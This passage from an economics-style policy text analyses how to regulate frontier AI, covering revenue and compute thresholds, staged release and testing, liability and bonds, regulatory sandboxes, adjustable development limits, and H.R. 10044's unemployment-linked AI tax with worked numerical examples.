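Combining two triggers trades one kind of mistake for another. Suppose compute and a capability test each miss 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. A rule that applies only when both triggers are met misses 19% of dangerous models but flags only 4% of harmless ones. A rule that applies when either is met misses 1% and flags 36%. The state laws impose their heavier duties only when both compute and revenue triggers are met, which spares small companies but misses more dangerous models. When the potential harm is catastrophic, the either-trigger rule is usually better. A cheaper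 compromise is to use compute to decide which models must be tested, and the test results to decide which ones face the expensive duty.

### Stopping just below the line

A threshold also affects how companies grow. Suppose a duty costs $20 million a year and starts at $500 million of revenue, and a company earns 10% on its sales. At the threshold it makes $50 million, and just above it only $30 million. With revenue of $R$ million, it gains from crossing the line only if

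$$0.1R - 20 > 50, \quad \text{or} \quad R > 700.$$

A company that could reach $600 million in revenue would make $40 million in profit at that level, so it does better to stop at $500 million. It might do this by turning customers away or moving a December contract to January. A developer whose revenue is doubling each year may jump from $400 million to $800 million and never face this choice, so the problem is worse for slower-growing companies.

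A gradual schedule removes the problem. Suppose the company bears 4 cents of cost for each dollar of revenue above $500 million, until it bears the full $20 million at $1 billion. Each extra dollar of revenue then adds 10 cents of profit before that cost and 4 cents of cost, so growth always raises the company's net profit. At $600 million of revenue, its net profit is $56 million. An audit can't be done in part, but the government can require the whole duty and refund part of its cost from a levy. The refund would be $16 million at $600 million of revenue and would shrink to zero at $1 billion.

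The lower a company's profit margin, the longer the phase-in must be. At a 10% margin, it must span more than $200 million of revenue ($20 million ÷ 10%). At a 2% margin, it must span more than $1 billion, and the schedule above would fail. A regulator that doesn't know the margins should choose a long phase-in.

### When the developer is more optimistic than the regulator

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask what the duty should be when nobody knows how much harm an AI model will do, and the developer privately expects less harm than the regulator does. In their setup, the developer can sell the AI model to some people in a first period and to everyone in a second. The early sales may reveal how much harm it does to other people.

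Suppose 100 million people would each pay $10 per period for a model. In each period it does either no harm to others or $40 of harm per user. The regulator thinks these are equally likely, so it expects $20 of harm per user. The developer thinks the chance of harm is 10%, so it expects $4.

**A tax on realised harm** makes the developer pay for whatever damage occurs. The developer expects to earn $10 per user and pay $4 in tax, so it releases the model to everyone at once. The regulator estimates that this release does $1 billion of net damage in the first period and gains back only $500 million in the second, because there is an even chance that the model proves harmful and the developer withdraws it.

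**A tax on expected harm** uses the regulator's estimate of $20 per user. The developer now loses $10 on each early sale, so it no longer releases to everyone, but it will still sell to some people in order to learn. Suppose a test on $n$ million people reveals the harm with probability $\sqrt{n/50}$, up to certainty at 50 million. If an answer is worth $V$ million dollars, the best test maximises

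$$V\sqrt{\frac{n}{50}} - 10n, \quad \text{which gives} \quad n = \frac{V^2}{20{,}000}.$$

The regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is harmless and worth $1 billion in the second period, so it values finding out at $500 million and would test on 12.5 million people. The developer thinks the chance is 90%, so it values finding out at $900 million and tests on 40.5 million people.

A higher tax of $28 per early user would bring this developer down to 12.5 million early users. But a developer that shared the regulator's view should pay only $20, and at $28 it would test on fewer than 4 million people. The regulator can't find out which kind of developer it faces by asking, because either would claim to share the regulator's pessimism to get the lower rate.

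Guerreiro and his co-authors propose limiting the number of users directly. In the first stage, the regulator allows at most 12.5 million users. Any developer at least as optimistic as the regulator wants to test on that many people or more, so it tests on the full 12.5 million, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. In the second stage, the regulator allows a full release if the test has shown the model to be harmless and otherwise orders the developer to withdraw it. By the regulator's estimate, the public gains $125 million.

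The result rules out only a single tax rate per user in the first stage, not taxes in general. A tax that took all the revenue of any developer that exceeded the limit would also work, though it would have the same effect as the limit. In the second stage an ordinary tax is enough, because the regulator can set it at zero for a model worth releasing and at the full price for one that is not.

The calculation also uses the regulator's beliefs to measure success. If the developer is right that the chance of harm is 10%, the two-stage rule leaves society $975 million worse off than an immediate release would.

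### What the early users can reveal

The two-stage rule depends mainly on the assumption that limited testing reveals the harm. In the model, harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so early users produce a small sample of the harm a full release would cause. That is plausible for bad medical advice or a coding assistant that leaks passwords, but much less so for rare misuse. If one user in 10 million would try to build a biological weapon, a test on 100,000 ordinary users has about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a test on carefully vetted users has an even smaller chance.

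Red-teaming, in which experts attack a model, can reveal dangers that ordinary users would not find. Guerreiro and colleagues mention it but analyse only tests on users. Red-teamers can show that a model is able to help with an attack, but not how many people would use it that way.

The regulator must also see the test results. In the model everyone sees them, but a real developer could choose lenient testers or leave out bad results, so this stage needs the same audits as any other report.

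Release also has to be reversible. A developer can switch off an AI model on its own servers, but it can't recall parameters that it has published or that someone has stolen. If release can't be undone, learning from it has no value in the theoretical model. The regulator should then simply allow the AI models whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest.

Finally, the economic model assumes that the AI system has already been built. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) let the developer choose how innovative to make its system, and more innovation brings more uncertainty. Testing and approval then no longer guarantee the best outcome, because the developer may choose the wrong level of innovation. Once a risky system exists and passes its test, the regulator has good reason to approve it, even if a more cautious system would have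 been better. A release rule therefore can't replace conditions on training. The economic model also has only one developer, so it leaves out the risk of losing customers to a rival during testing.

### Giving defenders a head start

Besides producing information, limited access can give defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers get the AI model. In Gans (2026), *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown weaknesses in the bank's software. The bank repairs the ones it finds, but the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. The policy-maker chooses how long defenders have the AI model to themselves and how much liability to impose for harm from a breach.

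Full liability is not always best, because an attacker that expects repairs will hurry. Suppose full liability leads the bank to spend another $5 million on repairs, which would cut expected harm by $8 million if the attacker kept its old pace. If the attacker speeds up and the cut is only $3 million, the extra repairs cost $2 million more than they save. During the exclusive period the attacker has no access to the model, so the bank can remove weaknesses before an attack begins. The best level of liability therefore never falls as the period gets longer, and full liability is best once the period is long enough.

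Everyone else also has to wait during the exclusive period. If wide access to the model is very valuable, say because hospitals and software companies need it, a shorter exclusive period may be best. The bank then does more of its defence in a race against the attacker, so weaker liability can also be best. In other cases, the best policy is to withhold the model or release it to everyone immediately. Gans also finds that when AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access is the best policy in more cases, though the exclusive period is not necessarily longer.

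The model applies when the bank's initial exposure is small, so it may be a poor guide for old systems full of known weaknesses. It also concerns how strongly the bank defends itself and doesn't determine how much the AI developer should pay. But it gives a regulator a reason to set the length of the head start and the level of liability together. If industry pressure shortens a head start from three months to one, the liability that suited three months may be too high.

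### Bonds, insurance and what a company can pay

A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI argues that liability works well despite disagreement about AI's risks. Guerreiro and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, though the two sources are partly discussing different people's disagreements. Liability spares the government from having to settle the dispute, because a court can assess the harm after it happens and doesn't need a forecast. But the developer still decides what to release based on its own forecast. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability does well when developers know much more about the risks than the regulator, the two have similar views, and courts can measure harm and trace it to a model.

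Compulsory insurance could replace the developer's forecast with the insurer's, because the insurer sets the premium. This works only if insurers will offer cover, but major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI liabilities from their corporate policies.

A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns, which is why the strict-liability track described earlier did little to make a risky developer safer. Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that this limit also gives companies less reason to buy insurance. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $60 million would cut its probability from 2% to 1%. The precaution would reduce the expected harm to the public by $100 million, but a developer with assets of $4 billion would save only $40 million in expected damages, so it skips the precaution.

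*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) considers a similar cap, under which a developer never pays more than its sales revenue and so ignores any harm beyond that amount. The paper proves that a tax on expected harm still leads to the right final release decision, but that the developer generally tests on too many people first. The two-stage limit works as before, because it doesn't depend on what the developer can pay.

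With a refundable bond, the developer deposits money before release and gets it back after, say, two years without serious harm. This prevents the company from spending the money before it is needed to pay for harm, or from moving a risky model into a subsidiary with few assets. But a bond can't be larger than the sum the company can raise. If the developer above deposits its whole $4 billion, it still has only $4 billion at stake and skips the precaution. If tying up the money costs it 6% a year more than the bond earns, the bond also costs $480 million over two years, eight times the price of the precaution.

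The refund date is also hard to set, because a bond refunded early won't cover harm that appears later, and holding it longer is expensive even for a developer whose model is safe.

Bonds are therefore better at enforcing promises than at covering catastrophes. A regulator could hold $50 million during a limited release and keep it if the developer exceeds the limit on users or withholds test results. The regulator could check for either violation without tracing any harm to the model, and almost any frontier developer could afford the deposit.

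### Do sandboxes supply the evidence?

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting where companies test new products, sometimes with temporary relief from certain rules. Guerreiro and colleagues see the EU's sandboxes and its bans on some high-risk uses as close to the policy their model recommends. The AI Act originally gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to set up at least one sandbox, so there has been little time to learn from them.

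The EU's AI regulatory sandboxes differ from the two-stage rule in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, where the first stage is compulsory and ends with a binding decision on release. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) explains that participation in a sandbox is voluntary and that the main services are free for start-ups and small companies. Authorities help participants understand the law, and each company leaves with a report that it can later use as supporting evidence in an audit. Because participation is voluntary, a developer that expects bad results can stay out.

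The quality of the evidence is also uncertain. Buscemi and colleagues describe the available tests as fragmented and unstandardised, with weak channels for feedback between developers and regulators. They distinguish a basic sandbox, which offers legal guidance, from an extended one, which adds technical tests of qualities such as accuracy, bias and cybersecurity. Only the extended kind could provide much new evidence about a model's dangers. They propose 15 requirements for its technical part, but there are no results yet from running such a sandbox.

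The evidence from older regulatory sandboxes is mixed. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted them since Britain's began, but the study that Guerreiro and his co-authors cite concerns their effect on companies' funding, which doesn't show whether they caught harmful products. Trials of self-driving cars are a more useful precedent because crashes are visible, investigators can usually trace a crash to one vehicle, and engineers can count crashes per mile. Regulators can count some AI harms, such as wrong advice, in a similar way, but they can't wait to count cases of AI helping with a biological weapon because they have to prevent the first one.

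Companies may also restrict access voluntarily. Guerreiro and his co-authors describe Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a limited release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a way to learn about risks before wider deployment. The project shows that a staged release of a frontier model is practical, but in a voluntary project the company judges its own results.

A sandbox for frontier models would have to be compulsory for models above a set threshold, limit who has access, and combine records of real use with red-teaming by evaluators the regulator chooses. Koh and Sanguanmoo would also let the limit on access change as evidence arrives. The regulator should publish what counts as failure before the test begins, because a developer with millions of customers waiting will dispute any standard set afterwards.

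## Revising rates and limits as evidence arrives

A limit on early access has to change as people learn more about a model, and the developer usually learns first. Asking the developer what it has learned doesn't help much, because it gains from a looser limit whether or not its model is safe. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo look for a rule that gives acceptable results whatever the developer learns, even if it learns nothing.

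### An entry fee and a hard limit

In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer and the regulator initially agree on the odds. The developer raises the technology's level step by step, for example by training with more compute. It can't go back, because people who have learned how to build something still know how. At each level, the developer may privately learn something about the harm, and it then decides whether to continue. At any given odds, the developer wants to go further than the regulator does, perhaps because other people bear part of the harm. The regulator announces in advance what the developer will pay if it stops at each level. It judges each possible payment schedule by its worst expected result across all the ways the developer might learn.

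Suppose a technology is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. (The numbers in this section's examples are illustrative.) Reaching level $l$ is worth $10l$ to the public if the technology is beneficial and does $l^2$ of harm if it isn't. The developer gains the same benefit but bears only a quarter of the harm. The public's expected net benefit is therefore $5l - l^2/2$, which is highest at level 5, while the developer's is $5l - l^2/8$, which is highest at level 20. With no rule and no new information, the developer goes to level 20, and the public's expected loss is 100.

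The best rule charges an entry fee of 32, charges nothing more up to level 8, and forbids higher levels. Level 8 maximises the sum of the two expected payoffs. The fee equals what a developer would expect to gain from reaching level 8 if it expected to learn nothing on the way. This guarantees the regulator an expected result of at least 40, the fee plus 8 of public benefit.

The developer will always accept the fee, because it could ignore any new information, so learning can only make entering more attractive. Below the limit there is no further charge, so the developer stops early only when it has become pessimistic. Because the developer bears only a quarter of the harm, the public is also better off if it stops there. With a charge per level, the developer could stop when the public would be better off if it continued. At 6 per level, a developer with no new information wouldn't start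 at all, although the public would like it to reach level 5.

The hard limit is for cases where a developer has become more optimistic. The regulator can't tell whether the developer has excellent reasons for its confidence or only slight ones, because the developer would ask to continue either way.

The limit is 8 rather than the public's preferred 5 because the regulator in this model counts the fee as a gain and accepts some extra danger to collect a larger fee. The limit would fall to about 6.7 if the regulator valued a dollar of revenue at 50 cents, and to 5 if it ignored revenue, which seems the right choice when the possible harm is a catastrophe.

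### When no news breeds optimism

Suppose the regulator instead charges 3 per level and sets no limit. If the developer learns nothing as it goes, it still stops at 8, and the tax works as well as the limit. But suppose harmful technologies sometimes produce warnings, such as a near miss, and beneficial ones never do. Then each level without a warning makes the developer more confident that its technology is beneficial.

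Past level 8, the developer will take another step if it puts the odds that the technology is beneficial at $(l+6)/14$ or better. In a bad pattern of learning, warnings are just frequent enough for their absence to produce those odds. By Bayes' rule, the share of harmful technologies that reach level $l$ without a warning is then

$$\frac{14}{l+6}.$$

The share of harmful technologies that reach a given level falls roughly in proportion as the level rises, but the harm each does grows with the square of the level, so expected harm keeps rising. If the highest possible level is 100, about 13% of harmful technologies reach it, and each does 10,000 of harm. By then the developer is 88% sure that its technology is beneficial, but at that confidence the public would have wanted to stop at about 38. The regulator's expected result is about −445 even including tax revenue, compared with at least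 40 under the limit.

A higher tax only raises the confidence that the developer needs to continue. *Robust Technology Regulation* shows that the worst pattern is slightly worse than this one, because a developer that expects a warning later will continue with less confidence now. But a tax that rises steeply enough with the level solves the problem, and a hard limit is the extreme case of such a tax.

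The guarantee greatly lowers the regulator's expected payoff if the developer learns well. If the developer discovered the truth right after entering, the expected payoff would be 650 under the tax but only 72 under the limit, because the limit would hold a beneficial technology at level 8. Avoiding this loss is the main reason to revise a limit.

### Whose evidence should move the limit

If the regulator also learns as the technology develops, the best guaranteed rule is still a fixed fee and a hard limit, but the limit changes only with the regulator's own beliefs. Suppose its tests raise the probability that the technology is beneficial from a half to two-thirds, and it expects no further evidence. The limit in the example then rises from 8 to 16. If the probability instead falls to a third, the limit falls to 4, and a developer already past 4 has to stop where it is. The regulator may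 also set the limit slightly higher because it expects to learn something useful from the extra development.

Regulators should treat test results they can reproduce as evidence, but not a developer's confidence. A regulator with neither its own evaluators nor auditors it trusts has almost no evidence on which to revise a limit.

How quickly the limit should move depends on where the evidence comes from. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about risks over time, however little it uses the technology. They find that adoption should be gradual and usually speed up later. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because there is more to lose. Joshua Gans, in a 2025 paper on learning about AI's harms, instead assumes that people discover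 harms by using AI. People then learn little by waiting, so faster adoption is often better, especially if they can reverse it.

Suppose an AI service is equally likely to provide 10 a year in benefits per person or do 14 a year in harm, so using it without knowing which loses 2 a year on average. If waiting a year would reveal the truth, waiting is worth 5 over two years, while an immediate full release is worth only 3, assuming the service can be withdrawn if it proves harmful. If only use reveals the truth, waiting is worth nothing and the immediate release is still worth 3. Releasing the service to a tenth of the population first is worth 4.8, if that is enough people to learn from. But if the service can't be withdrawn after a full release, that release loses an average of 2 in each of the two years.

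Frontier AI probably involves both kinds of learning. Testers can find a model's ability to write malware within weeks, while its effect on how well children learn to write may take years to appear. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both at once. Its best rule is a cap on how far the technology may go by each date, and the cap moves as the regulator learns from use and from waiting. The developer pays no entry fee and no charge below the cap, because the regulator in the model gives no weight to revenue. The cap still works if the regulator is wrong about how much more risk the developer would accept than the public. If a developer that accepts more risk than the public chooses to go slower than the cap, the public loses nothing on average.

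Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, of all the rules with the best guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never want to replace halfway through. That matters for a government that can't bind its successors. But the proof covers a single developer with no rivals, and they leave open where the cap should be and who would enforce it. They don't argue that AI already needs a cap.

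### When honesty makes next year's terms worse

A menu of credits is much harder to revise without breaking a promise. In the menu described earlier, Alder, whose units of safety cost 4 each, adds 16 units for a credit of 96 and keeps 32 after costs. Birch, whose units cost 8 each, adds 8 for a credit of 64 and breaks even. After a year, the regulator knows each developer's costs. If it can rewrite the terms, it will offer Alder 64 for 16 units, which leaves Alder no surplus, and offer Birch 96 for 12 units.

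Alder can see this coming. If it takes Birch's option in the first year, it still keeps 32, and in the second year it gets Birch's new terms and keeps 96 − 48 = 48. Over the two years it makes 80 by hiding and 32 by being honest. To reveal itself in the first year, it therefore needs a credit of

$$64 + 32 + 48 = 144.$$

But Birch would want that option too. Its 16 units would cost 128, so it would gain 16. In the second year it would turn down the terms meant for Alder and leave the scheme. Laffont and Tirole called this a "take-the-money-and-run" strategy when they analysed the problem in 1988.

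Economists call Alder's reluctance the ratchet effect. In the classic case, Soviet factory managers held back output because planners would raise the next year's target after a good year.

The regulator can still separate the two developers by asking Alder for more work and Birch for less. If it offers 144 for 18 units or 48 for 6, neither developer gains by choosing the other's option. The last two of Alder's 18 units cost more than they are worth. Over the two years, the average net value is 154, compared with 160 if the regulator could promise to leave the original menu alone. The loss is small, but only if the regulator sees the problem in advance. If it offered the original menu and then changed it, both developers would choose Birch's option.

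### Letting developers keep what they reveal

**Multi-year terms** help if the information is out of date by the time the regulator can use it. Suppose the menu lasts four years, and the regulator can use what it learns about Alder's costs for only one year after that. Alder then needs an extra 48 over the term, or 12 a year, so its annual credit rises from 96 to 108. Birch would lose 20 a year on that option, so it would not choose it. If the regulator could use the information for another four years, Alder would again need 144 a year and the problem would return. AI developers' costs change quickly, so a term of three or four years may be long enough.

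**Fixed review dates** stop the regulator from reopening the terms whenever a developer does well, but they can also lead developers to delay improvements. British water companies work under price controls that last five years. Suppose a company finds a way to save £10 million a year and loses the benefit at the next review. It keeps £50 million if it starts in the first year of the period but only £10 million if it starts in the last, so late in the period it will wait until after the review. The regulator can avoid this by letting a company keep each saving for five years from the day the saving begins.

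**Industry data** can replace a company's own record. If each developer's credit depends on the other developers' costs, a developer that cuts its own costs keeps the whole saving. This works better if the credit follows percentage changes in rivals' costs, falling by 10% when they fall by 10%. If the regulator instead set the credit equal to rivals' costs, and Alder and Birch were the only developers, Alder would get 8 a unit and Birch would get 4, which wouldn't cover Birch's costs. When there are only a few developers, the regulator also has to watch for an agreement among them to keep reported costs high.

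These promises should cover only what the regulator learns about a company's costs. New evidence that models are more dangerous than everyone thought should change the terms for all developers, and the regulator should write this into the original rules.

### H.R. 10044 and a rate tied to unemployment

A legislature can also commit to a formula instead of a fixed rate, as Representative Greg Casar's H.R. 10044 would for a tax on AI. Casar and two colleagues introduced the bill on 6 August 2026, and the House referred it to its tax committee and its education and workforce committee, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an online summary, lists no votes on it. Like Sanders's bill, the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

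A company would owe 2% of the market value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliates, whichever is greater. Casar explained in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* that he uses two bases to stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. The token charge is larger only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. That could happen to a company that processes many tokens without selling them at full price.

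These rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less. Above that, both would rise by formula. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. PRIA uses the U-4 measure of unemployment, which also counts people who have given up looking for work and is usually a few tenths of a point above the headline rate. The tax would start a year after the bill became law. All revenue would go to a new agency that funds jobs in fields such as child care and construction.

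Suppose, for illustration, that each rate rose by half a percentage point for every point of unemployment above 5%. (The bill uses a different formula.) A company with $10 billion of taxable revenue would owe $300 million at 5% unemployment and $400 million at 7%. Tying rates to unemployment avoids the ratchet effect, because no single company has much influence on national unemployment, so no developer could lower its rate by hiding its own success.

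*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) quotes Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job losses are wrong. That is only partly true, because although the rate would stay low, a 3% tax on revenue would raise more as sales grew, even if nobody lost a job. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the tax would have raised about $0.8 billion from them if all of it had been taxable.

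### Does unemployment measure AI's effect?

Unemployment rises for many reasons. In April 2020 it reached almost 15% because of the pandemic, and the illustrative schedule would have raised the tax on AI revenue to about 8%. The emergency clause might have prevented that, but an ordinary recession probably wouldn't qualify as an emergency.

AI can also hurt workers without making them unemployed. *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026), a summary of another bill from Senator Warner's office, describes AI as mainly changing jobs at present, not eliminating them. A translator who loses half her clients but still works ten hours a week isn't counted by the headline unemployment rate or U-4. A broader official measure, U-6, would count her if she wanted full-time work, but H.R. 10044 doesn't use it. The bill would pay the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year to study effects like lower pay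 and shorter hours, but the findings wouldn't change the tax rate.

Even real job losses could be hard to see in the unemployment rate. If AI put a million of the roughly 170 million people in the US labour force out of work, and half quickly found other jobs, the rate would rise by about 0.3 percentage points, not much more than the sampling error in a monthly figure. The Tax Foundation, which opposes an excise tax on AI, points to an unemployment rate of 4.4% and sees only a weak case that AI is the main reason for the slow market in entry-level office jobs.

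Lawmakers could tie the rate of a token tax to layoffs that employers attribute to AI. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a separate bill that would make large employers report such layoffs. But employers buy the tokens, so they would have a reason to attribute layoffs to other causes if their reports raised the tax.

Unemployment measures how many people need work better than it measures how much harm AI has done. That may be good enough for a tax that funds jobs, since a laid-off worker needs a job whatever the cause. But a charge meant to price dangerous capabilities shouldn't depend on unemployment at all. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution doubt that a specific tax on AI would do as much as its supporters hope.

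### Late, noisy and missing figures

Other proposals show how much a trigger's wording affects its speed. The *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (Office of Senator Bennet, 2025) would start extra unemployment benefits in a state when its average unemployment rate over the latest three published months reached 5.5%. According to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026), Senator Brian Schatz planned a bill that would set off a government response when national unemployment exceeded 5.5% for two consecutive quarters.

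Suppose unemployment jumps from 5% to 6% in February and stays there. The three-month average passes 5.5% when the March figure comes out in April. The two-quarter rule cannot trigger until the June figure comes out in July. The slower rule is less likely to react to a brief rise, which matters more for a tax that companies have to plan around than for benefits that people need immediately.

A trigger can also fail when a change is permanent. Under one existing test for extended unemployment benefits, a state's unemployment rate among insured workers must be at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years, according to a summary by the Office of Senator Bennet (2025). The senator's bill would drop this requirement. If AI permanently raised that rate from 4% to 6%, the state would pass the test at first but fail it once the comparison years were also at 6%. An AI tax with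 the same look-back would then fall even though unemployment was still high.

Revisions matter most if the rate changes in steps. If the tax rose by one percentage point when unemployment passed 5%, a revision from 5.0% to 5.1% would cost the company with $10 billion of revenue another $100 million, compared with $5 million under the gradual schedule. The simplest solution is to use the first published figure and never reopen old bills. Unemployment rates usually change little in revision, but job counts can change a lot. In September 2025, the government's preliminary revision cut its March job count by 911,000.

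Sometimes there is no figure to revise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics never published an unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown had stopped the survey. A formula should therefore specify what replaces a missing month's figure.

### Carbon taxes that respond to missed targets

Switzerland's levy on heating fuels rose automatically when emissions from those fuels missed set targets. The levy began at 12 francs per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2008 and had reached 36 by 2010. Emissions in 2012 were above the target of 79% of their 1990 level, so the levy rose to 60 francs in 2014. After further missed targets it rose to 84, then 96, and in 2022 to 120 francs, the legal maximum. Companies and households knew the targets and possible increases years ahead.

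The Swiss formula has an advantage over H.R. 10044 because it responds to the quantity the levy is meant to reduce, but it responds slowly. A two-year gap between missing a target and paying a higher levy is tolerable for boilers that last 20 years, but it could span several generations of AI models.

An adjusting tax gradually comes to work like a limit, because the rate rises until companies meet the target or the rate reaches its ceiling. It therefore suits harms for which Weitzman's comparison favours a quantity limit but a temporary overshoot is tolerable. If crossing a threshold even once would be unacceptable, the government still needs an actual limit.

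A similar rule for AI could raise the levy if attacks on the industry's models succeeded too often in the regulator's tests. The number of incidents that developers report would be a bad measure, since each honest report would push up the rate. With only a few developers, each would noticeably affect the industry's average attack success rate. That is harmless if developers can lower the average only by building safer models, but not if they can train their models to pass the tests.

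### A procedure for reviews

The levy, the credits and the limit need different rules for revision. This table gives one workable set.

| | Levy rate | Credits for safety work | Limit on training or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator observes | Sales, prices and its own estimate of harm | Changes in other developers' costs | Its own tests and verified incidents |
| Who decides | A formula, within a range set by law | The agency, every four years | An expert panel, every six months |
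| How far it may move | A quarter of the current rate per year | As far as rivals' costs have moved | Down by any amount, up one step at a time |
| What happens if data are missing | The last rate continues | The old terms continue | The limit stays where it is |

The formula should be set in the law or in a general rule, because a court may otherwise strike it down, as the EU General Court did with the Commission's fee method. The law should also leave the agency some room to correct the formula, because harm estimates will change in ways no legislature can anticipate. Even a rate that can rise by at most a quarter each year can more than double in four years.

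The limit moves down faster than up because wrongly loosening it may let the developer train or publish something that nobody can take back, while wrongly tightening it makes customers wait six months for a better model. Each increase should be small enough that evidence from the previous one is still relevant. A developer that wants a faster increase can pay for more tests, as long as the regulator chooses the testers. If the regulator has also promised a deadline for new capabilities, the rules should state that the limit takes priority if the two conflict.

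The rules on suspension need the tightest wording, since every affected company will ask for it in a bad year. A minister could freeze the levy for 90 days in a declared emergency, with published reasons, after which it would resume unless the legislature voted otherwise. The limit should stay in force during a freeze. Between reviews, the panel should be able to change the limit only to tighten it, by halting a training run or a release when a test or an incident reveals a danger the panel hadn't considered. The halt would last until the panel had examined the evidence, and the panel would have to confirm the new limit or restore the old one by a fixed date.
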